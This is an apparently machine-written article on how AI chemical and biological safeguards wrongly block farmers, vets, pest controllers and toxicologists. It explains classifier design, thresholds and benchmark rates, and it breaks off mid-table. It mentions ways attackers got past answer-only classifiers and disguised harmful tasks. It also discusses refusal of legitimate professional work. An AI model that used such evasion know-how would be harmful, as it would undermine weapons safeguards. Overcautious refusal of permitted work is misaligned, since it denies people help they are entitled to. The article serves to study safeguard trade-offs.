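# False Positives of Chemical and Biological AI Safeguards in Agriculture, Pest Control, Veterinary Work and Toxicology

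## What the safeguards are and what counts as a false positive

CBRN safeguards are the rules, filters and training that AI companies use to try to keep their models from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The chemical and biological safeguards also affect farmers, pest controllers, veterinarians and toxicologists, who deal with poisons and infections every day and whose questions about them can resemble questions about weapons. A false positive occurs when a safeguard blocks a legitimate request from one of these people or routes it to a weaker model.

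Companies knowingly accept some false positives. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company expected to frustrate legitimate users but blocked the questions anyway because it thought misuse could be catastrophic.

### A poisoned dog, layer by layer

Suppose a client's dog has eaten anticoagulant bait, which kills rats by stopping their blood from clotting. The pest controller who laid the bait asks an AI model how the poison acts in dogs and when the first signs appear.

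The account rules apply before a user types anything. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version that took effect on 12 November 2026, forbids designing, making or acquiring chemical and biological weapons, as well as altering an agent to make it deadlier, more persistent or harder to treat. The dog question is far from anything the policy forbids, and the policy states that its prohibitions do not categorically exclude any industry. The companies enforce their rules with software because a written rule cannot stop anyone by itself.

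A safety classifier, a separate and smaller AI system, first decides whether to let the request through. On the Fable models, the classifiers check every request together with everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns that material the user never typed can therefore cause a block. For example, if the controller attaches a supplier's data sheet on fumigants, the classifiers check that as well.

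The main model comes next. It has had refusal training, which teaches it to decline certain requests itself. When it refuses, it writes a reply after reading the question. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trains this behaviour separately from its classifiers so that the two do not share blind spots.

A classifier also checks the answer and can cut it off midway. OpenAI does this in two steps. A fast classifier flags any conversation that touches on biology or chemistry, then a slower "safety reasoner" matches the model's answer to a category of threat and blocks it if it is high-risk. The fast classifier could easily flag the dog question because it is about a poison, but the safety reasoner should allow the answer.

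The last layer monitors accounts over time. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human, and the outcome can range from extra monitoring to a ban. OpenAI also tells users of two of its GPT-5.6 models that a run of flagged biology requests can bring temporary extra checks on every request from the account, whatever its subject. For businesses that build on the company's models, OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a developer page written around GPT-5, describes a warning email after repeated high-risk requests and a loss of access if they continue, usually after seven days. A single question about one dog will not trigger this, but a pest-control firm whose software sends hundreds of poison questions a week is presumably more exposed. Both companies state that a block or a warning notice does not in itself mean the user broke a rule.

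It is hard to say whether the dog question would pass on the Fable models. Anthropic lists toxicology among the dual-use subjects (those that serve both beneficial and harmful ends) that it sends to a weaker model, Claude Opus 5. It also lists "understanding symptoms" among the everyday questions that should now pass. A question about a poisoned dog fits both categories, and Anthropic does not say which takes precedence. A user who starts with Opus 5 avoids the problem, because that model does not switch to another model on biology or chemistry questions, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

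### Four outcomes and two rates

A request is either legitimate or harmful, and the system either answers it or blocks it. That gives four outcomes.

| | The system answers | The system blocks or downgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate request | Correct answer | False positive |
| Harmful request | False negative | Correct block |

Two rates summarise the table. The false-positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of all legitimate requests. The detection rate is the number of correct blocks divided by the number of all harmful requests.

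SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, measured the detection and false-positive rates of OpenAI's models with a test called BioTIER. OpenAI reports that the safeguarded version of GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused (its detection rate) and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, a false-positive rate of 4.7%. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had a detection rate of 66.2% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

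Suppose ten of every 10,000 biology requests are harmful (the ten is invented; the true share is unknown). At Astra's rates, the safeguards would catch about eight of the ten and wrongly stop about 470 of the other 9,990. At Sol's rates, they would catch six or seven and wrongly stop about 100. Astra, the newer system, would therefore catch one or two more harmful requests and block about 370 more legitimate ones. Because harmful requests are rare, even a small false-positive rate produces far more wrong blocks than right ones.

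These numbers overstate how often ordinary users encounter false positives. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benign set of 144 prompts, many of them deliberately close to the boundary. If SecureBio used the same set for both models, the difference between 1% and 4.7% is about five prompts.

A safeguard's detection rate and false positive rate mean little without each other. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening biological sequences for hazards, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did not engage with 82.8% of the toxin sequences in the test, but also did not engage with 37.6% of the benign ones. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 engaged with every sequence, including the toxins, so it would look like a nearly perfect safeguard if judged only on false positives.

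The false-positive rate also depends on which questions are tested. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early Anthropic classifier wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. Neither set represents farm chemistry or clinical toxicology, but a working toxicologist's questions are probably more like those in GPQA. A low average across all users may therefore understate how often a toxicologist's questions are wrongly flagged.

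A false-positive rate also depends on what counts as a block. In the neighbouring field of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) found that the same run of a filter had a false-positive rate of either 11.70% or 1.51%, depending on how one counted cases that the filter had passed to a human reviewer. Fallback, the practice of passing a blocked request to a less capable model, raises the same difficulty. A count of fallbacks gives equal weight to a pest controller who gets a sound answer from Opus 5 and loses very little, and to a laboratory that needed the stronger model for a long analysis and may have lost its reason for subscribing.

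The false positive rate also depends on how filters are combined. If two independent filters each wrongly stop 2% of legitimate requests, and either can block alone, together they stop 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. If they always erred on the same requests, the total would stay at 2%. OpenAI trains its model and its classifiers separately, which makes it harder for an attacker to get past both but also increases wrong blocks to the extent that their errors are independent. A two-step check reduces wrong blocks because both steps must agree. If a quick classifier flags 10% of harmless messages and a careful one wrongly blocks 5% of those, 0.5% of harmless messages are blocked.

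### Three complaints under one name

These calculations depend on someone first sorting the requests into legitimate and harmful. The company and the blocked professional may sort them differently, and when they do, "false positive" covers three separate complaints.

One kind of false positive is a plain mistake, in which the software misapplies the company's own rule. Anthropic defines a false positive this way, as the classifier firing on content that is "out of scope". In the sequence test, Haiku 4.5 rejected one harmless sequence because it treated the letters B and Z as invalid codes, but *BioFirewall* notes that both are standard. File hashes and encoded strings have also set off weapons filters because they look like attempts to disguise a message, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, a help page for an older model. An agronomist whose spreadsheet is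 full of such strings could be blocked even though no rule prohibits the work. Engineers can reduce such errors with better training data or a larger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, at a constant level of resistance to attack, larger versions of the early Anthropic classifier generally made fewer errors on chemistry questions.

A block inside the safety margin is different, because the company intends it. The margin covers requests that are very likely harmless but lie close to the forbidden area. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) calls the Fable 5 safeguards "deliberately conservative". The margin exists because a person with bad intentions can make a dangerous task look like routine research, and a filter that blocks only obvious danger would miss it. Shrinking the margin is partly an engineering problem and partly a decision about how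 much risk to accept. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic also uses "false positives" for the margin blocks that remain, so its everyday use of the term covers both deliberate blocks and mistakes.

The remaining complaint is about the rule itself. A toxicologist at an animal-feed company might ask Fable 5 how a mould toxin damages a pig's liver and find that Opus 5 has answered instead. The work is legitimate, so to the toxicologist this is a false positive. But Anthropic treats toxicology as dual-use and has said that Fable will keep blocking dual-use professional biology. If the question falls into that category, Anthropic would count the block as correct, and a more accurate classifier would block the question more reliably. Only a narrower rule or verified access would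 help the toxicologist. Verified access means looser safeguards for users whose identity, employer or purpose Anthropic has checked.

SecureBio has built this disagreement into its test. One BioTIER set has 149 prompts on dual-use research that models should refuse to answer for the general public but answer for verified researchers. SecureBio gives models credit for refusing them. Astra's 4.7% therefore excludes complaints like the feed toxicologist's, however many people share them. Published false-positive rates can fall towards zero without any change for professionals in dual-use fields.

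Blocking the same question can also be a mistake on one model and a correct application of the rules on another. Anthropic designed the Sonnet 4.5 filters to stop extended weapons-making workflows, not general scientific discussion, so blocking a question about pig livers would have been a mistake there. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's and sends dual-use toxicology to Opus 5, so on that model the block may be intended.

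People outside Anthropic often cannot tell which complaint applies. In July 2026, before the rewrite, researchers testing Fable 5 on medical problems found that it refused standard cases of inherited metabolic disease and ordinary questions from medical licensing exams. Either the documented biology classifier was blocking questions far outside its stated scope, or a safeguard that Anthropic had not described was responsible. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) does not settle which, because the researchers could see only the questions and the model's answers. A veterinarian who gets a single refusal has less evidence than they did.

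### Refusals that have nothing to do with weapons

Some refusals of questions about poison have nothing to do with the CBRN rules. Someone who asks how much rat poison is lethal could be a toxicologist writing a safety label, a person planning to poison a neighbour's dog, or a person at risk of suicide. Anthropic forbids help with self-harm in a separate part of its policy, and it also forbids facilitating violence against animals or promoting cruelty to them. The policy makes no explicit exception for pest control or euthanasia, although its sentence about industries suggests that Anthropic does not mean to prohibit either.

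OpenAI likewise tests its models on self-harm and violence separately from biology, using conversations in which no single message reveals the intent. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* acknowledges that automated systems can detect a worrying signal but miss what the person meant, so the company also reviews the context in cases of possible violence. Users can appeal the resulting decisions.

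Under a separate rule, Anthropic lets businesses use Claude to recommend a treatment or dose for an individual if a qualified person reviews the advice and the patient knows that AI produced it. A clinic using Claude to treat a farm worker exposed to a pesticide would have to meet both conditions. The rule mentions only human patients, so it doesn't cover a vet's dosing question, though a cautious model may still refuse to answer one. Similar conditions apply to machines that release or mix hazardous chemicals, at levels that could injure someone, without human approval of each action. These conditions could well cover an automated crop sprayer, in which case its operator would need a qualified person able to stop it at any time.

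The form of a refusal gives a rough clue to its cause. Anthropic lists four subjects on which the Opus 5.5 classifiers switch models or block the request: cybersecurity, biology, the development of large language models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The list does not include self-harm or animal cruelty, so if the model stays the same and writes a polite refusal about harming animals, the refusal more likely comes from its training than from a classifier. The *Usage Policy* names programmes for adjusted safeguards only in cybersecurity and the life sciences, so a pest controller refused under the cruelty rule can rephrase or complain but has no such programme to apply to.

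## Where farm, veterinary and poison science overlaps with weapons rules

Governments had to separate farm poisons from war poisons long before AI companies did. The Chemical Weapons Convention classifies poisons by their intended use, while export controls and laboratory rules mostly use the name of the organism or toxin. A text-only filter can check names far more easily than purposes, so it is more likely to wrongly flag people who routinely work with listed organisms and toxins.

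### Purpose tests and named lists

The treaty defines toxic chemicals very broadly. The text published by the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty) covers any chemical that can kill people or animals, disable them temporarily or do them lasting harm through its chemical effect on the living body. Rat poison, sheep dip, the chlorine in a farm's water treatment and the drug a vet uses to put down a horse all fit this definition. The ban exempts them when they are intended for permitted purposes, which include agriculture, industry, research, medicine and protection against toxic chemicals, as long as the types and quantities suit those purposes.

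The same chemical can therefore be lawful or a weapon, depending on its purpose. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the general purpose criterion. A herbicide could count as a chemical weapon if someone deliberately used its toxicity to harm people or animals. Quantity also matters, so a pest-control firm can keep enough bait for its customers, but a firm with no customers would have to justify holding 50 tonnes.

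The treaty also has three lists, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no peaceful use, and Schedule 3 includes chemicals that industry may make in large quantities. OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019) repeats the official warning that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Chlorine, for example, is a choking agent that appears on none of the schedules, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* points out, but using it as a weapon is still illegal.

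One entry in Schedule 2 covers a whole family of phosphorus compounds that share a structural feature. The insecticide fonofos has that feature and would have been a false positive, so the drafters exempted it by name. Anyone who writes a filter around chemical families will run into the same problem, and will need someone who knows pesticides to notice it.

The Biological Weapons Convention applies a similar purpose test to germs, but the rules laboratories follow day to day are lists. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program regulates 63 organisms and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. It names them in its *Select Agents and Toxins List*, which it reviews at least every two years, and requires facilities that do research with them to register. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls, keeps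 a *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) and a *List of Plant Pathogens for Export Control* (2022).

These lists differ from each other and change over time. The 2012 US *List of Select Agents and Toxins* included three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that make cattle, pigs, sheep and goats abort. The current US list includes none of the three, but the Australia Group's list still includes them all. A cattle vet's question about brucellosis could therefore involve a listed or an unlisted agent, depending on which list a filter's designers used.

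A name on a list is also only the start of the rule. Most entries come with conditions about strain, form or use.

| Entry | List | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Avian influenza virus | US select agents | Low-pathogenic strains |
| Newcastle disease virus, which infects poultry | US select agents | Strains that fail a defined test of virulence |
| *Ralstonia solanacearum*, which wilts potatoes | US select agents | Everything except race 3, biovar 2 |
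| Aflatoxins, which moulds produce | Australia Group | Naturally mouldy grain from which nobody has extracted the toxin |
| *Clostridium perfringens*, a gut bacterium | Australia Group | Strains that do not make epsilon toxin |
| Botulinum neurotoxins | Australia Group | Authorised medical products packed for clinical use |

### Pest control

Many insecticides are organophosphates, a group of phosphorus compounds that also includes nerve agents. Nerves signal to muscles by releasing a chemical called acetylcholine, and an enzyme, acetylcholinesterase, breaks it down to stop the signal. Organophosphates block this enzyme, so the signal continues and overstimulates muscles and glands. This is the primary mechanism of the whole group, including crop insecticides, veterinary tick and flea treatments, and nerve agents, according to *Mechanisms of Organophosphate Toxicity and the Role of Acetylcholinesterase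 Inhibition*.

Pesticides and nerve agents also share a history. In December 1936, Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company I.G. Farben, was looking for pesticides when a spilled drop of a new compound narrowed his pupils and restricted his breathing. According to *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*, a 1935 ordinance required the company to report the event to the German War Office. The compound became tabun, the first of the G-series nerve agents. Until then, Schrader's research had been ordinary agrochemistry, and a safety filter would have had no grounds to block it.

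Modern insecticides differ from nerve agents mostly in potency. *History of Organophosphorus Compounds in the Context of Their Use* counts over 100 organophosphorus pesticides and herbicides in current farm use and attributes their relative safety to how quickly they break down. Rapid breakdown can't be the whole difference, because the OPCW notes that tabun and sarin also persist only briefly in the environment. The World Health Organization classifies insecticides by the dose that kills rats, from "extremely hazardous" to "unlikely to present acute hazard". *Pain in the acephate* places acephate, a common ant killer, in the "moderately hazardous" class.

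A fumigant and a chemical weapon can be the same molecule, so only the setting, quantity and purpose separate the two uses, not potency. *Chemical weapons a guide*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), notes that armies used chloropicrin in the First World War and that it is now used as a fumigant. Chloropicrin is on Schedule 3, as is hydrogen cyanide, which fumigators have long used against insects and rodents.

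No anticoagulant rat poison appears on the schedules, so the chemical overlap with weapons programmes is slight, but routine questions about these products can sound like a poisoner's. A good bait works slowly so that rats do not connect it with feeling ill, so a pest controller may ask about "delayed" deaths in mammals that "don't notice" the poison.

Ordinary questions in these fields can contain alarming words. A greenhouse manager asks why an organophosphate has stopped killing aphids and which product with a different mechanism to try next, which puts "acetylcholinesterase" and "overcome resistance" in one sentence. A fumigator asks how long a treated grain store must stay closed and what gas level is safe for returning workers, which combines a toxic gas, an enclosed space and people. A contractor who wants to stop spray drifting into a school garden has to mention droplets, wind and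 children. Which words count as alarming, here and below, is a reader's judgement, and a classifier's actual triggers may differ.

### Toxicology

To limit harm from poisonous substances, toxicologists measure how toxic they are, usually by the median lethal dose, or LD50, the dose that kills half of the test animals. *ApisTox* (Adamczyk, Poziemski and Siedlecki, 2024), a dataset on honey bees, uses LD50 because American, European and British regulators do. The paper reports that results for rats can vary 3- to 11-fold between laboratories. A careful toxicologist therefore asks for several published values for each substance, which looks like a request for a collection of lethal doses.

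Antidotes cause a similar problem, because explaining how an antidote works means explaining how the poison works. According to *Organophosphorus Poisoning*, atropine counters the overstimulation that organophosphates cause. *From Mechanisms to Materials* reviews the chemistry of detoxifying organophosphates and treats pesticides and nerve agents as one class of toxic compounds. A doctor treating a poisoned farm worker needs much of the same knowledge as a military medic. The treaty permits both kinds of work, since protection against toxic chemicals is one of its named purposes.

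Some medicines are developed from poisons. Anthropic uses the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, to argue that beneficial and harmful requests are hard to tell apart. Its developers isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The example supports that argument, but it also shows that a broad block on toxicology can obstruct useful research, because a filter that stopped people isolating dangerous venom components would have hindered the drug's development. Making antivenom also starts with venom, and the refusal benchmark BioSecBench-Refusal includes an antivenom task.

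Much of the field deals with small doses over long periods, which has little in common with weapons work. *Uncovering Analytical Patterns for Hazardous Components in Agricultural Production Systems* reports a higher incidence of Parkinson's disease among farm workers with long exposure to organophosphates. An exposure assessor studying such workers estimates how much pesticide reaches them through the skin and lungs over a season. A residue chemist compares the residue on a lettuce at harvest with the legal limit. A weapons programme has little use for either result, but questions about this work still contain "absorption through the skin", "inhaled dose" and the name of a nerve poison.

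The feed toxicologist from the previous section asked how a mould toxin damages a pig's liver. If the toxin is an aflatoxin, it is on the Australia Group's control list but not on the US select-agent list. The Australia Group controls only toxin that has been isolated or extracted and material that someone has deliberately contaminated, so its controls don't cover a load of mouldy maize, let alone a question about a pig that ate it. But a filter that reacts to the toxin's name would treat the question as if it were about purified toxin.

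### Veterinary science

Anthrax, botulism and foot-and-mouth disease are primarily livestock problems. Grazing animals pick up anthrax spores from soil, cattle get botulism from spoiled feed, and foot-and-mouth disease spreads quickly through cattle and pigs but rarely infects people. The causes of all three are in Tier 1 of the US list, the category for agents of greatest concern. The Australia Group's list also includes the rabies virus and the *E. coli* strains that abattoirs test for, so a vet is likely to discuss something on it every month.

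Weapons programmes and vets deal with the same organisms, and both need to know how these spread and how to identify them. But a vet usually wants to recognise a disease, contain it and get rid of it, and seldom needs to grow the organism.

Anthropic notes that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it is meant to protect against. The Australia Group exempts an agent once it is in the form of a vaccine that is licensed or authorised for trials, including veterinary trials, but it does not exempt the live culture at an earlier stage. A vaccine developer can therefore work with controlled material for years to make an uncontrolled product, and their question about growing the virus would look much like one from someone planning to cause harm.

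Drugs for euthanasia and sedation fall under the chemical rules. The schedules list no barbiturates, the class that includes the common euthanasia drug pentobarbital. But the OPCW says chemicals that act on the central nervous system can come under the general purpose criterion if they meet the definition of a toxic chemical, and a drug that stops a horse's heart plainly does. Veterinary use differs from weapons use in who uses the drug, on what and in what amount.

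A dairy vet who finds three cows dead overnight may suspect anthrax and ask how to take a sample without opening the carcasses and how to send it to a laboratory. Without the cows, this reads as a request from someone who has anthrax and wants to transport it. A government vet might ask a model which farms would spread foot-and-mouth disease fastest, to decide where to halt animal movements first. The answer would be equally useful to someone who wanted to start an outbreak where it would do the most damage. In a more routine case, a horse vet checking a euthanasia dose has to use the word "fatal".

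### Plant science

The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition covers harm to humans and animals, but not plants. Crop diseases come under the biological rules, where the lists differ even more than they do for livestock. The US list has six crop pathogens and the Australia Group's core list has 18, with four on both. The Australia Group lists wheat stem rust, wheat stripe rust and rice blast, which plant scientists around the world work on constantly, but the US does not.

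A crop weapon would harm people by reducing a country's food supply or income, not by infecting them. Most of these organisms are already present in farm fields somewhere. The overlap becomes serious when scientists study how a pathogen changes. The Australia Group also controls genetically modified organisms that carry certain genes from listed pathogens, including genes that could increase the ability to cause disease. Its examples of such an increase include greater virulence, a wider range of hosts and resistance to countermeasures. Plant pathologists study these traits as part of their normal work, because a new strain of rust that can infect a previously resistant wheat variety has undergone this kind of change.

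A wheat breeder might ask which mutations let a rust strain overcome a resistance gene, and how to infect seedlings evenly to see which survive. An adviser to rice growers might ask why a fungicide no longer controls blast. A forecaster might ask how far spores will travel on next week's wind, to warn farmers downwind. Nobody would want a model to answer the same questions about a human disease. A filter built with good knowledge of biology should be able to distinguish the two, since the text usually names the host. But a given company's rules may not treat crop pathogens more leniently than human ones.

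### What a filter can check

A treaty inspector who doubts a farmer's story can visit the farm, weigh the drums and compare the amount with the acreage. A filter has only the text, so it cannot confirm the quantity, the place or the person's identity, which the purpose test depends on.

A filter can read a user's stated purpose, but anyone can falsely claim to be a vet. A person who wants help with anthrax, however, generally has to mention anthrax. Names are therefore the most dependable evidence a filter has, which pushes its designers towards the list method even when the rule they want to enforce is about purpose. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids making weapons, which is a rule about purpose, but the Fable 5 filter goes by subject and sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

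A cautious filter based on the legal lists also ends up stricter than the law. The lists have footnotes that exempt most farm and veterinary work, but users' questions leave out the details needed to apply them. A poultry vet writes "Newcastle disease" without the strain's score on the virulence test, and a potato grower writes "bacterial wilt" without the race and biovar. The filter then has to treat the organism as a controlled strain.

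A reasonable objection is that modern classifiers are language models rather than keyword searches, so they can judge what a person is trying to do with anthrax. Anthropic's August 2026 rewrite, which added detailed exemptions for benign uses, suggests that this works to a considerable extent. Diagnosing, treating, labelling and disposing are recognisable tasks, and they make up most of what a pest controller or farm vet needs.

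Judging by task works less well when the legitimate task is itself worrying. The vaccine developer wants to grow the virus, and the wheat breeder wants to infect the seedlings. Rewording the rule can't separate these people from an attacker who describes the same work, but some evidence from outside the conversation would, such as an employer, a registered laboratory or a professional licence.

### Turning a toxicity predictor around

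The best-known case of one tool serving both peaceful and harmful ends comes from drug discovery. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described it in a 2022 paper, and Ekins reproduces the paper's opening in a set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. Ekins's company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, had built software that generates new molecules and scores them. The scoring normally rewards activity against a disease target and penalises predicted toxicity. The team said it had never thought about misuse before a Swiss government laboratory invited the company to a conference on how such technology could go wrong. It then tried rewarding toxicity instead of penalising it.

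In less than six hours the software generated 40,000 molecules that scored within the team's chosen threshold. They included the nerve agent VX, several other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the model predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent. The team had steered the search towards compounds like VX, so finding similar compounds is less surprising than it sounds. The toxicity predictions still surprised the team, because the training data contained no nerve agents.

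Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so the toxicity figures are only predictions, and designing a molecule on a computer is far from making it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that the team showed how easily someone can redirect such software but did not show how toxic the new molecules are. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* calls the work a wake-up call.

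The demonstration has limited bearing on chatbot filters. The software was a specialised molecule generator running on the company's own server, so it would never have passed through a filter on Claude or ChatGPT. Its underlying code resembled tools that anyone could download. The link to chatbots is indirect, in that a capable general model might help a less skilled person build or adapt something similar. The authors withheld details of the method, and Ekins says the editor and reviewers cut more. The slides also recommend waiting lists and controlled interfaces for generative tools, which are similar to the safeguards that now hinder toxicologists.

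Pesticide design software has to both seek and avoid toxicity, so neither goal alone reliably shows whether a tool is dangerous or safe. *Towards Rational Pesticide Design with Graph Machine Learning Models for Ecotoxicology* (Adamczyk, 2025) describes the aim as "high lethality to pests" together with low toxicity to other species. A designer has to reward toxicity to aphids and penalise toxicity to bees in the same search. Developers have a strong incentive to use software because registering a new active ingredient costs over $300 million and takes about 12 years.

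The ApisTox dataset covers the toxicity of 1,035 compounds to bees, and 296 of them count as toxic under the American threshold of 11 micrograms per bee. Adamczyk, Poziemski and Siedlecki (2025), in *Evaluating machine learning models for predicting pesticides toxicity to honey bees*, trained a range of models on most of the compounds and tested them on the rest. On the newest fifth of the compounds, the test closest to real design work, the best method scored 0.48, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It found about 42% of the compounds that are toxic to bees, and about 73% of those it flagged were toxic. Models first trained on drug-like molecules mostly did worse.

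These results are also a reason for caution about the 40,000 molecules. Both projects used software to predict the toxicity of chemicals unlike those it was trained on, and in the bee project, where the actual toxicity was known, the software missed more than half of the toxic chemicals. That error rate can't be applied to the 40,000 molecules, though, because the other project concerned toxicity to people rather than bees and used different models and data.

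The bee researchers also reported that pesticides are chemically similar to molecules that are toxic to humans, though their evidence for any special resemblance is weak. A rule of thumb for recognising pesticide-like molecules accepted 70.9% of the ApisTox compounds and 71.4% of Tox21, a standard toxicity dataset, but it also accepted 67.4% of a set used to study which molecules enter the brain. These results do suggest that such general chemical properties would do little to help a filter tell whether a molecule was meant for agricultural or military use.

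The target species is a better clue to a request's purpose. A request to make a compound deadlier to aphids and harmless to mammals describes a pesticide, which would be of little use to an attacker. Even this clue is weak for a new rat poison, because rats are mammals and much of what kills them will also kill people.

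## How classifiers and refusal training decide what to block

A safety classifier learns what to block from examples, which are based on written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes this process for a chemical-weapons filter that Anthropic built in 2025, and includes the rules. Anthropic followed the same process when it revised the Fable 5 biology filter in August 2026. Problems in the rules, the examples or the training can each lead a classifier to wrongly block a fumigator or a toxicologist.

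### Rules and examples

Anthropic calls its rules a constitution, and the 2025 version has a forbidden list and a permitted list. The forbidden list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and evading export controls or supplier checks on chemicals in Schedules 1 and 2. The permitted list has about 40 kinds of harmless chemistry, including common medicines, cleaning products, water purification and the chemistry of farm soil. The permitted list also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as fraud and hacking, because Anthropic wanted this classifier to ignore them.

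Taken literally, these rules would allow almost all farm work. Even the fumigant chloropicrin is on Schedule 3, which the forbidden list does not mention. But some entries are vague, such as the ban on "data on how to access chemical laboratories", which a toxicology student looking for a placement might ask for. The permitted list includes "accessing a college laboratory", presumably so that such requests are not blocked, but it has no entry for pesticides, veterinary drugs, poisoned patients or toxicity testing.

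Anthropic then turns the lists into examples, using a language model trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse. The model writes questions for the categories on both lists, with harmful and harmless answers. Software creates more examples by translating and rephrasing these and by adding known tricks for getting past filters. Anthropic also includes harmless conversations collected from contractors rather than real users.

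A subject may barely appear in the training data if it is missing from the permitted list and few contractors would think of it. The classifier's decision then depends on how closely the subject resembles others in the data. A greenhouse manager's question about insecticides that block acetylcholinesterase is probably worded more like the forbidden examples about nerve agents than the harmless ones about soap.

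Examples made from the permitted list improved the classifier's resistance to attack by over 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless requests can be strict without blocking too many of them. In early experiments, Anthropic also reduced wrong blocks by adding permitted categories for subjects that a previous version had blocked too often. If someone notices a similar gap for pesticides or veterinary medicine, fixing it would take only a few lines of text and another training run.

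The fix is less promising for questions close to the forbidden categories. The 2025 team had software that generated attacks along with harmless questions, but left its output out of the chemical filter's training data because the harmless questions resembled the forbidden categories so closely that they made the data noisy. A toxicologist's everyday questions are similarly close to those categories. Leaving such examples out may have improved the classifier overall, but it also left the classifier with little training in telling these users' questions from forbidden ones.

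### Scores and thresholds

The 2025 system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. The request classifier read each request inside a template containing a question about whether the conversation was harmful. Its score was the probability it gave to "harmful".

While the main model is writing, the answer classifier estimates after each token (a word or part of a word) the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The answer stops as soon as one estimate exceeds a threshold, even if all the earlier ones were low. A long review of fumigant toxicity therefore has many more points at which it could be wrongly stopped than a one-line answer about ventilation.

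Under the template, the classifier must also flag any dialogue too garbled to understand and any attempt to teach the main model a cipher, regardless of content. This probably explains why file hashes and encoded strings have set off weapons filters. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a help page for developers, adds that long instructions with complex conditional logic can look like an attempt to conceal something. An app that advises on pesticide labels may need such instructions, since what a label allows can depend on the crop, the dose, the weather and the days left until harvest.

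Anthropic tested many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the pair that caught the most attacks while staying within three limits on false positives. The filter could add at most 0.5 percentage points of refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. On single questions from WildChat, the whole system could wrongly refuse at most 5%.

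None of the three limits was specific to a profession. A pair of thresholds could satisfy all three and still block every question about rat poison, provided such questions were rare in the test sets.

A classifier built only to stop attacks can make a product unusable. Anthropic's 2025 prototype classifier, built to resist paid attackers, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. An improved classifier for the same rules refused about 1.74%. It combined a longer list of permitted content, better training data and new thresholds, so it is unclear how much the thresholds contributed to the drop.

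The safety margin also depends partly on thresholds. In a document on jailbreaks (attempts to get past safeguards) that uses an example from cybersecurity, Anthropic says it can adjust the margin's size and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic again chose a wider margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model had become more capable there. Its safeguards trigger less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but more often than Opus 5's. Safeguards on a newer model can therefore block a harmless question that an older model would answer, even if the newer model's classifier is more accurate.

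### The published rates

Anthropic tested the 2025 chemical filter on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. The filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. With the filter, the model blocked 95% of a large set of attacks, compared with 14% without it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that evaluates the question and answer together. The old answer classifier evaluated only the answer, and attackers exploited this by having the model write answers that looked innocent without the question. The change should also help some legitimate users, although Anthropic did not test that. For example, a gas concentration looks less alarming next to a question about when workers can safely re-enter a grain store.

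Reading everything with a large classifier is expensive, so the final system first uses a probe, a very simple classifier that relies on work the main model has already done. As the main model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute *h* anyway.

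The way Anthropic trained the probe should protect people who use alarming words innocently. The training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so signs of harm have to persist to raise an alarm. It also heavily penalises confident alarms on harmless text, since a single alarm blocks everything that follows. This should help a vet who writes "fatal" once, but it may not help a toxicologist whose whole answer is about fatal doses.

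Anthropic compared four designs on the same measures. A serious weakness here means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| Design | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
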